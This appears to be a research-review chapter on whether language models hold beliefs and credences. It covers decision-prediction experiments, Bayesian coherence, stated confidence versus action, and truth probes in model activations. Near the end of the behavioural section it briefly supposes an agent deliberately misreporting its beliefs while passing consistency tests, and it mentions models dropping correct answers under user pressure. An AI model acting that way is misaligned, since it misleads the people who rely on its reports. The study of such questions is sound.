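Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the claim is, and the model answers with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or one of five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One asks, for example, whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 present four decisions in three ways each. One version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a third. Another states that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

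These three prompts offer a bet with the same payoffs as the earlier one on the restaurant, so someone who cares only about the average result should treat them alike and take the bet at any credence above 1/3. The other prompts replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's credence. The probability that the model states varies around *z*. The chance that it says yes to a decision, such as screening the patient, follows this formula:

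logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *z* is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), the natural logarithm of its odds. For example, a credence of 0.6 has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and a logit of about 0.405. A probability of 1/2 has a logit of 0. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how one model responds to one prompt. Smolin and Wilder estimate them from the model's answers and require *b* to be positive, so a higher credence always makes the model more likely to act.

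Suppose *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 1. The model's threshold, where it is equally likely to act or not, is the value of *z* at which 0.69 + logit(*z*) = 0, which is 1/3. If *z* is 0.6, the formula gives 0.69 + 0.405, or about 1.10. This is the logit of 0.75, so the model acts 75 per cent of the time.

If *a* = 2.77 and *b* = 4, the threshold is still 1/3, because 2.77/4 is also about 0.69. But when *z* is 0.6, the formula gives 2.77 + 4 × 0.405 = 4.39, or odds of about 81 to 1 and a 99 per cent chance of acting. A larger *b* therefore makes the model act more as if it had a firm rule.

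| Credence *z* | Chance of acting if *a* = 0.69 and *b* = 1 | Chance of acting if *a* = 2.77 and *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 89% | over 99.9% |

The formula's success is informative only if the formula is simple. If any rule were allowed to connect *z* to the answers, a single number could encode all 16 in its decimal places. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and two hidden numbers per case instead of one, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

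### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested the method on cases they had not used to estimate *a* and *b*. They inferred *z* from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they did the reverse. One of their measures is how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order when the model's real answers to them differ. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

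The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse, and scores generally rose with capability. A higher *z* made weak models only somewhat more likely to act, while strong models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold.

The scores for weaker models may be slightly too high, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which their software could read all 16 answers. This rule excluded none of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases but 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

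They then made the test harder by predicting answers to a kind of prompt that they had left out when fitting the formula. For instance, they used the prompts about probability thresholds and about how bad different mistakes would be to predict how a model would bet. They also used two subjects to predict the third, and in the hardest version both the subject and the kind of prompt were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions lost more accuracy for less capable models. These results are the strongest evidence in the study, because a rule that merely summarized decisions about kidney patients would not help predict votes in a game of Werewolf. However, the predictions accounted for less of the variation when Werewolf was the new subject and Smolin and Wilder inferred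 *z* only from the answers about likelihood.

Asking a model 16 questions to find out what it thinks is inconvenient. For the best models, asking only for a numerical probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as the improvement over a chance score of 0.50. For example, if all the other answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the fraction would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 per cent. A weak model's stated probability was a much poorer guide to its decisions.

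The experiment also suggests that a model can seem to contradict itself while holding a single credence. A model might say that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease and then refuse a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, even though the bet is worth taking at any probability above a third. Both answers could come from the same credence if the model bets only when it is at least 70 per cent sure. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but such framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Among three models that Smolin and Wilder compared closely, GPT-5.6 Terra came nearest to using the threshold in its instructions, and Gemma 3 4B was furthest from it.

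Smolin and Wilder don't say whether such effects are irrational, because a reluctance to bet may just be caution about risk. They suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily exact probabilities. That would make those models rather like people, who can be fairly sure a restaurant is open without having a number in mind.

### Different reasoning, different answers

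A model's credence may also depend on the particular reasoning it writes before answering. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each subject. For each case, they had the model write five passages of reasoning without asking it for a probability. They then had it continue from each passage five times and give a probability each time, which produced 750 answers for each model and subject.

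Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different passages about the same case. Differences between the passages typically accounted for about half of the variation among the answers to one case. For example, a model might put the chance that Jamie is a werewolf at 20 to 30 per cent after one passage, and at 50 to 60 per cent after another.

A second version used 20 passages per case and put all 16 prompts to the model after each one. A credence inferred from answers after one passage usually predicted other answers after that passage better than it predicted answers after a different one, sometimes by a wide margin. But its predictions were still useful when the passage was different. The weights seem to give different conversations a similar starting credence, which the reasoning in each conversation then shifts.

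These results don't show how large the changes were. If all 25 answers about a patient lay between 28 and 32 per cent, half of that variation would hardly matter. Smolin and Wilder also didn't run this experiment on either GPT-5.6 model. Still, the changes complicate Schwitzgebel's condition that a belief\* should be stable unless new evidence appears, since the model had the same evidence each time. A strict reading of the condition would count the changes against belief\*, but a more lenient one seems fairer, because a person who thought through the same game on two different days might also reach different conclusions.

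### Whether the credences fit together

Smolin and Wilder consider one claim at a time, but a believer's credences in different claims should also be consistent with each other. The probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1. "It will rain or snow" shouldn't be less probable than "it will rain", and two descriptions of the same event should have the same probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly respect such rules within a single conversation, but that models often break them when the answers come from separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model that has given rain a probability of 0.6 can subtract that figure from 1 to get 0.4 for no rain, even if it has no settled credence about rain. Answers from separate conversations are therefore a better test of whether the model brings the same credences to each one.

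Credences should also follow Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. The new odds of a claim should equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a Werewolf player gives Jamie a 20 per cent chance of being a werewolf, which is odds of 1 to 4. Jamie then makes an accusation that a werewolf would be three times as likely to make as a villager. The odds become 3 to 4, so the player's credence should rise to 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

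In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that did not write out any reasoning failed to make Bayesian updates accurately, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

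Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. If a Werewolf player greatly overestimates how often werewolves stay quiet, she will do better by giving silence less weight than her estimate implies. So a model that departs from Bayes' theorem may still be responding sensibly to evidence.

Larger models seem to break rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones, according to earlier findings cited in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). But a model's credences can change without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and its probabilities drift during the early answers. If a coherent believer could predict which way her credence would move, she should already have moved it.

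None of this rules out belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's credences break the rules of probability too, and we don't conclude that people believe nothing. But it is harder to say exactly what a model's credence is when figures from separate conversations may be inconsistent with each other.

### Stated confidence and action

A model might state a probability and then act as if it had a very different one. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs suggest, and found that their actions were often inconsistent with their beliefs.

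Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed more exact tests. They gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation with the same information, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings, one with a lot of reasoning and one with very little.

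Their first test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model seems to have about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, while only 10 of the other 60 do. The stated probability was right on average, but the risk was 50 per cent among the patients the model diagnosed and about 17 per cent among the rest. The diagnoses therefore contain information that the stated probability left out.

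All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test to some degree. To measure how much information the model's stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues tested how much better they could predict who was ill when they also knew the model's action.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
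| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

A model that chose both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass this first test, so Yamin and colleagues added a second. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The choices clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Six more fitted a weaker version of the requirement, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it.

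These tests assume only that a model's preferences depend on whether the patient is ill, and not on other details of the case. Without that restriction, odd enough preferences could explain any choices. The tests don't require us to know what the preferences are.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. If a model puts the probability of high blood pressure in a group of patients at 50 per cent, and the probability of a certain disease at 30 per cent for patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent for the rest, it should put the probability of the disease for the whole group at 20 per cent. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical method, and no model was consistently the best. A believer can act on credences that are not fully coherent, and models that did well on the tests of action did not always do well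 on this one.

These results need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Yamin and colleagues find that stated probabilities leave something out, while Smolin and Wilder find that they are good measures of belief. Yamin and colleagues compare an action with a single stated probability, which can vary from one conversation to the next. Even if a model had a perfectly definite credence, a slightly noisy report of it would fail their test, because the action would give further evidence of that credence. Smolin and Wilder allow for this noise by inferring the credence from many answers. When they ran a similar test on the inferred credence, the most capable models' decisions contained little further information about the truth. By their measure, the average violation was below 5 per cent.

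Smolin and Wilder's results are harder to reconcile with those of Pal and colleagues, who found that models acted against their beliefs, although the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study are newer. The type of question may also matter. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models could decline to answer questions. The confidence the models expressed did not guide when they declined, even when the penalties for mistakes made declining the best choice. That confidence was about the model's own answer rather than about a patient or a player. A model could have a useful credence about kidney disease but be poor at judging when it is likely to be wrong.

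Differences between what a model says and what it does may also come from its preferences. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by Yamin and colleagues found that models tend to go back to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. A model that orders too many tests may therefore have an accurate credence but give more weight to a missed diagnosis than the user asked.

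### Agents that doubt their own conclusions

Someone is epistemically akratic if she believes something while also believing that her evidence doesn't justify it. Agolli asks whether an AI agent could be akratic in this way. In the main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit part of it. A reviewer with an excellent record finds no specific mistake but warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but continues to believe it.

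Agolli argues that requiring an agent to drop a conclusion that has received a warning could make the agent worse, even though it seems obvious that the agent should drop it. In an invented example, 1,000 conclusions have all received a warning, but the reasoning was sound for 100 of them and unsound for the other 900. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one it keeps. It scores 0 if it drops everything and 100 − 900 = −800 if it keeps everything.

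Now suppose an internal signal controls which conclusions the agent keeps, and it is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones. The agent keeps only those 140 conclusions and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning can't use this signal. It has a separate check, whose verdicts are correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. But the check rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and most of these rejections are wrong, since 57 of the 101 conclusions are sound. If the agent had to follow the check's verdicts, its score would fall from 50 to 37.

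The assessment is still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the assessment rejects are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. The agent could therefore keep believing the rejected conclusions but check them before reporting them.

These figures show only that such an agent is possible. Agolli accepts that no study has found a current system with the required signal. Two conflicting sentences from a model would also not be enough to show that it is akratic, because it might believe neither. The agent would count as believing the conclusion only if it relied on it as a premise in further work, and as doubting the justification only if the doubt affected how it reported the conclusion and whether it asked for a check.

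A coding agent could meet these conditions in a modest way. It might keep building on the assumption that the settings file is in "config", while warning the user in every report that it hasn't properly confirmed this. The agent could have both attitudes without contradicting itself, because one is about the file and the other is about the evidence. Schwitzgebel's Juliet, by contrast, has conflicting dispositions about a single claim, that the races are equally intelligent.

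Agolli suggests an experiment to test whether the two attitudes are separate. Researchers would change the internal signal and see whether this changes which conclusions the agent keeps but not how it assesses them. They would then change the reviewer's record and see whether only the assessment changes. This would be better evidence than a mismatch between stated confidence and action. An akratic agent might well fail Yamin and colleagues' first test, because it would report a low probability but act on a signal that tracks the truth. However, an ordinary agent that rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10 per cent would also fail.

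### Limits of the evidence

Yamin and colleagues, like Smolin and Wilder, study questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a player is a werewolf. The researchers also choose the claim in advance, so the results can't show which other claims a model has beliefs about. By contrast, a coding agent looking for a file may have to consider dozens of folders, including some nobody has mentioned.

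Most of the decisions are also isolated. The model reads about a case, makes one choice and never learns the outcome. An agent at work has to use its beliefs over many steps and may have to revise them along the way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gives some reason for caution about longer tasks, because all the models it tested were overconfident about whether they would succeed, and several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. Smolin and Wilder leave tests of belief-based predictions beyond single decisions to future work.

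Their experiment covers only some of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*. It tests whether a model gives consistent answers and uses the same credence in different decisions, but not whether it draws conclusions about other subjects or keeps its view when someone objects. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard for responding to objections: a model shouldn't give way more often on answers it is confident about than on answers it is less sure of. Agolli describes an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which Gemma 3 12B behaved somewhat like this. It was very sensitive to contrary advice below a certain level of confidence and abruptly became resistant above that level. But Agolli also cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers because a user challenged them.

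Prediction also has limits as a test of belief, as the thermostat example showed. If a hospital program recommends screening above a fixed risk of kidney disease, that threshold is enough to predict its recommendations perfectly, but few people would say the program believes anything. The capable models do far more, since the same formula predicts their choices in medicine, Werewolf and social science. Someone who thinks belief requires more than useful prediction will still say the models are only more versatile than the program.

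The tests also cannot show that a model is sincere. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both of their main tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated credence. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could match that behaviour while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A functionalist would also want to know whether a single internal state produces all 16 answers, and further answers could not settle that.

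## Looking for beliefs inside a model

To study what produces a language model's answers, researchers can read every activation while the network processes a sentence, change any of them, and run the same sentence again from the same starting point. No neuroscientist can do this with a person. But the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, relate to what the model takes to be true.

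### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, like the ones used to read the Othello board from a small model's activations. To build one that separates true sentences from false ones, researchers give the model many sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". For each sentence they record the activations at one layer, normally at the last word, because information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole sentence. They train the probe on these numbers and a "true" or "false" label for each sentence, but never show it the sentences.

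A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* were 0. A sentence with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 2.5, which gives *p* = 0.92. One with activations 0.2 and 1.4 would have a total of −1, which gives *p* = 0.27. Training adjusts the weights until the values of *p* match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a "truth direction" if sentences further along it are more often true.

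A probe could memorize its training examples, so it has to be tested on new ones. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, inventions and chemical elements, and tested each probe on the subject they had left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the new statements correctly, although the highest figures came from a set about capital cities that overlapped with the training data.

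As with Othello-GPT, such a result shows that the activations contain the information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that it doesn't show that the network uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions. Training rewards the probe for accuracy, so it may likewise extract an opinion that the model doesn't have.

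A probe can also fail to find information that a model contains. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict a reasoning model's final answer to a question. A linear probe was right 31.85 per cent of the time, while a more flexible one, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 87.98 per cent of the time. A flexible probe might be solving the problem itself, so the researchers trained an identical one on random labels. It predicted the model's answers no better than chance.

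A probe of this kind is a natural way to look for an occurrent belief, because it shows which answer the model is heading towards at a given moment. But the model may not take that answer to be true, as with "Lyon" in the quiz.

### Searching without labels

Probes that learn from labels need questions to which people already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. They pair a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with the answer "Yes" and then with "No". Exactly one version is true, so they look for a direction in the model's activations that classifies one version as true and the other as false.

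The words "Yes" and "No" would provide an easy but useless way to tell the versions apart. To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible. If *p*₊ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version and *p*₋ the probability it gives to the "No" version, the penalties are:

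Consistency: [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]²

Confidence: [the smaller of *p*₊ and *p*₋]²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the method also needs the confidence penalty.

| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
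| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The third and last rows show why the probe's output isn't a credence, as Levinstein and Herrmann note. Even if the model's credence were exactly 0.6, training would push the probe's output towards 0.99. Neither penalty depends on which sentences are true, so the method sorts the sentences into two groups without showing which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling made it more accurate, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

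Across ten sets of questions, the unsupervised probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer. These averages cover five of the six models, because the sixth had already trained on most of the questions. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the unsupervised probes missed a good deal of the information that a probe could find.

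Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to encourage the models to answer wrongly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is what we would expect if the model still represented the right answers but gave them less often. However, the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

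### Trouble with "not"

Someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun will reject the sentence "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements from two of Azaria and Mitchell's collections to check whether a probe that labels a statement true also labels its negation false. They then trained new probes on all the original statements and the negated statements from one of the two collections.

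| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the model, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated scientific facts, because it would have got each negated statement wrong whenever it had got the original right. The actual scores lie between these two figures, so the probes were apparently responding to some feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in others.

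The unsupervised method did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on pairs of sentences and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, although both penalties were close to zero. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to keep both penalties low. At the last layer, its output averaged 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, whether or not they were true.

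Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a further weakness. The method assumes that once subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a sentence, the next most prominent is the model's knowledge, but it could be something else.

### What else a truth direction could track

Better data can train a probe to handle negation. A harder problem is that researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled. Most educated people believe settled truths, textbooks contain them, and anyone can check them online. A probe that had learned to detect what most people believe, rather than truth, would do very well on a test about the capitals of Europe, but it would be wrong about popular misconceptions and would reflect only majority opinion on unsolved questions.

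Adding more rules of logic doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a sentence is both true and commonly believed. It should then give a probability of 0.3 that the sentence is false, not commonly believed, or both. These probabilities also add up to 1, so a direction for this mixed property could satisfy the consistency penalty just as well as a direction for truth. The same is true if any other property replaces "commonly believed".

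A model may also represent what a particular person believes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, to identify the beliefs of a story's protagonist. Most heads were useless for this, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. A probe could therefore find a character's belief rather than the model's own.

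In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models separate what someone believes from what is true. If a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, it answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They found that one part of the activations, the "slot", holds the colour in either case, while a separate mechanism, the "router", selects the view the question is about. They showed this by swapping activations between the two kinds of question. According to Steele's page on the work, putting the slot activations for Anna's colour into a question about reality moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to her colour in three models. The same swap with the router had an effect of at most 16 per cent.

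This result is striking if you think of a belief as an item stored in a "belief box". The slot contains a colour but nothing that marks it as the real one, so a researcher who found "blue" there wouldn't know whether it was Anna's view or the model's. Whether a content counts as believed would have to depend on how the rest of the network uses it, and the box was originally a metaphor for that kind of use.

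Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the directions other researchers had described as a model's "beliefs" are also sensitive to the text before a sentence. Some sensitivity is appropriate, because one sentence can support or undermine the next. But if a story makes a probe classify "Paris is in Spain" as true, the probe may be tracking what is true in the story.

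### Four conditions

In response to these failures, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as "belief-like", each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. The probe that had learned to detect "not" fails this condition, even though it gave opposite verdicts on the sentences in each pair, as logic requires. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since someone could train a model on lies. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. A model trained on lies might then fail the condition even if it reasoned perfectly from its training data. That seems wrong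 as a general account of belief but tolerable as a way to start looking.

Coherence requires the truth values assigned to related sentences to be consistent. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this requirement because they do well on positive sentences and badly on their negations. A coherent representation should also assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should extend to conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".

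Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. A representation that separated truths from falsehoods about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. So would a direction that pointed toward truth for numbers but toward falsehood for cities. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a mild failure of this kind, in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different when the statements contained a negation.

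The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. A representation that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output would fail. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true and altering its activations along the supposed truth direction to see whether its answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test. A model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation to give advice and not just to label sentences.

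The use condition is the hardest to test, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". They can't make such a simple prediction about a belief. An honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would produce quite different text.

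Uniformity is the condition most open to dispute. A dispositionalist would have no reason to care whether a model represents truths about cities and numbers in the same way, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is pragmatic. They allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in a sense, without a single belief-like representation. They looked inside models partly because behaviour offered little evidence of belief, since models could not collect on bets and did no long-term planning. That was fair in 2024, but coding agents now carry out long tasks, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* shows how much a model's decisions can reveal. The case for requiring uniformity is therefore weaker now.

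### Newer probes

Some of the early failures have become less serious. In a comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes seemed to generalize better in the larger LLaMA-2 models, out of versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separated clear truths from clear lies with 94 per cent accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than the largest of those models. It concludes that a model giving a wrong answer may have determined the right one at an earlier stage. That is possible, but a probe's accuracy doesn't establish it without evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

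Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. They put linear probes on single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. The truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data. Results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism.

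This is the most direct evidence so far that language models meet the conditions, and it answers the worry that probes only find information the model doesn't use. It leaves open whether the changes in behaviour were the ones a change of belief should produce, since an intervention can reliably change behaviour without working through beliefs, as making a person dizzy does. The models' moderate coherence also weakens the case, though people are only moderately coherent too.

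Most of these probes sort sentences into true and false. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for something more like credences. Its models read long sequences of symbols from a process whose state they can't observe. A "belief state", in this technical sense, is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the possible hidden states after seeing the symbols so far. Linear probes could recover these probabilities from the activations of ordinary language models.

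The researchers tested whether next-symbol probabilities alone could explain what their probes found. Two hidden states can make the next symbol equally likely to be 0 or 1 and differ only in what comes after it, so a system that tracked only the next symbol would have no reason to distinguish them. For a process called Mess3, where probabilities over hidden states carry the same information as next-symbol probabilities, the activations showed nothing extra, as they should. However, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that a model represents its uncertainty in the same way across sequences. These "beliefs" are also about hidden states of an artificial process, and finding them doesn't show that a model has credences about matters such as whether a patient has kidney disease.

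### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this research starts at the wrong level. Their main argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. People accept a claim when they treat it as settled in deciding how to act, whether or not they believe it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

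The coding agent might act on the claim that the settings file is in "config" when a mistake would do no harm, but refuse to when editing the wrong file could crash the server. If its evidence is the same both times, perhaps it only accepted the claim without believing it. Like beliefs, accepted claims affect what a system does, have to be fairly consistent with one another, and can concern any subject. So a representation of what the agent accepts could satisfy the conditions for belief, and Friedman and Duede conclude that probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief.

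Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers tend to find the concepts they bring with them. In the work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified squares as black and white or as belonging to the player whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede propose first observing what models do as the instructions, tools and earlier conversation change, and only then looking for mechanisms. They take this approach from neuroscience, where biologists had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that reach the whole body. The biologists realized only after watching the fish hunt that those signals were mainly communication, and that prey produce local ones. Using local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

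The best reply is that behaviour can't separate belief from acceptance by itself either. A person who is 90 per cent sure that a restaurant is open may walk there on a fine evening, but phone first if she would go hungry should it be closed. Her credence is the same in both cases, but she acts differently because being wrong would be worse in the second. The agent's caution about the server might have the same explanation, in which case its belief never changed. To find out, researchers could vary the stakes and check whether the internal representation changes when the behaviour does. If it stays the same, it is more likely to be a credence, and if it changes with the stakes, it is more likely to be something like acceptance. Friedman and Duede think designing data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, but they don't say it is impossible.

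Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede observe that we can report this result without mentioning beliefs at all. That is an advantage for someone deciding how to deploy a model, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the models changed their minds or only began to act as if they had. Friedman and Duede's positive point still stands, because nobody would know which representation to call a belief without first knowing what believers do, and the condition of use is itself partly about behaviour.

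Chalmers is more hopeful about internal methods. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes "thought logging" as a goal, meaning a running record of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes. For the coding agent, the log might show the belief that the file is in "config" disappearing when the agent finds the folder empty. Existing probes are far from this because each detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A log would also need a rule for what to record. A log of standing beliefs would raise the same counting problem as Cynthia's beliefs about the beer. A log of occurrent thoughts might avoid most of that problem, since the agent may never compute the further claims.

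### Bits and beliefs

Researchers have measured how much information models can store, but that amount may not be even a rough count of a model's beliefs. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network, usually a weight), but only when each fact appeared around a thousand times in training. With a hundred appearances, they stored about half as much. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

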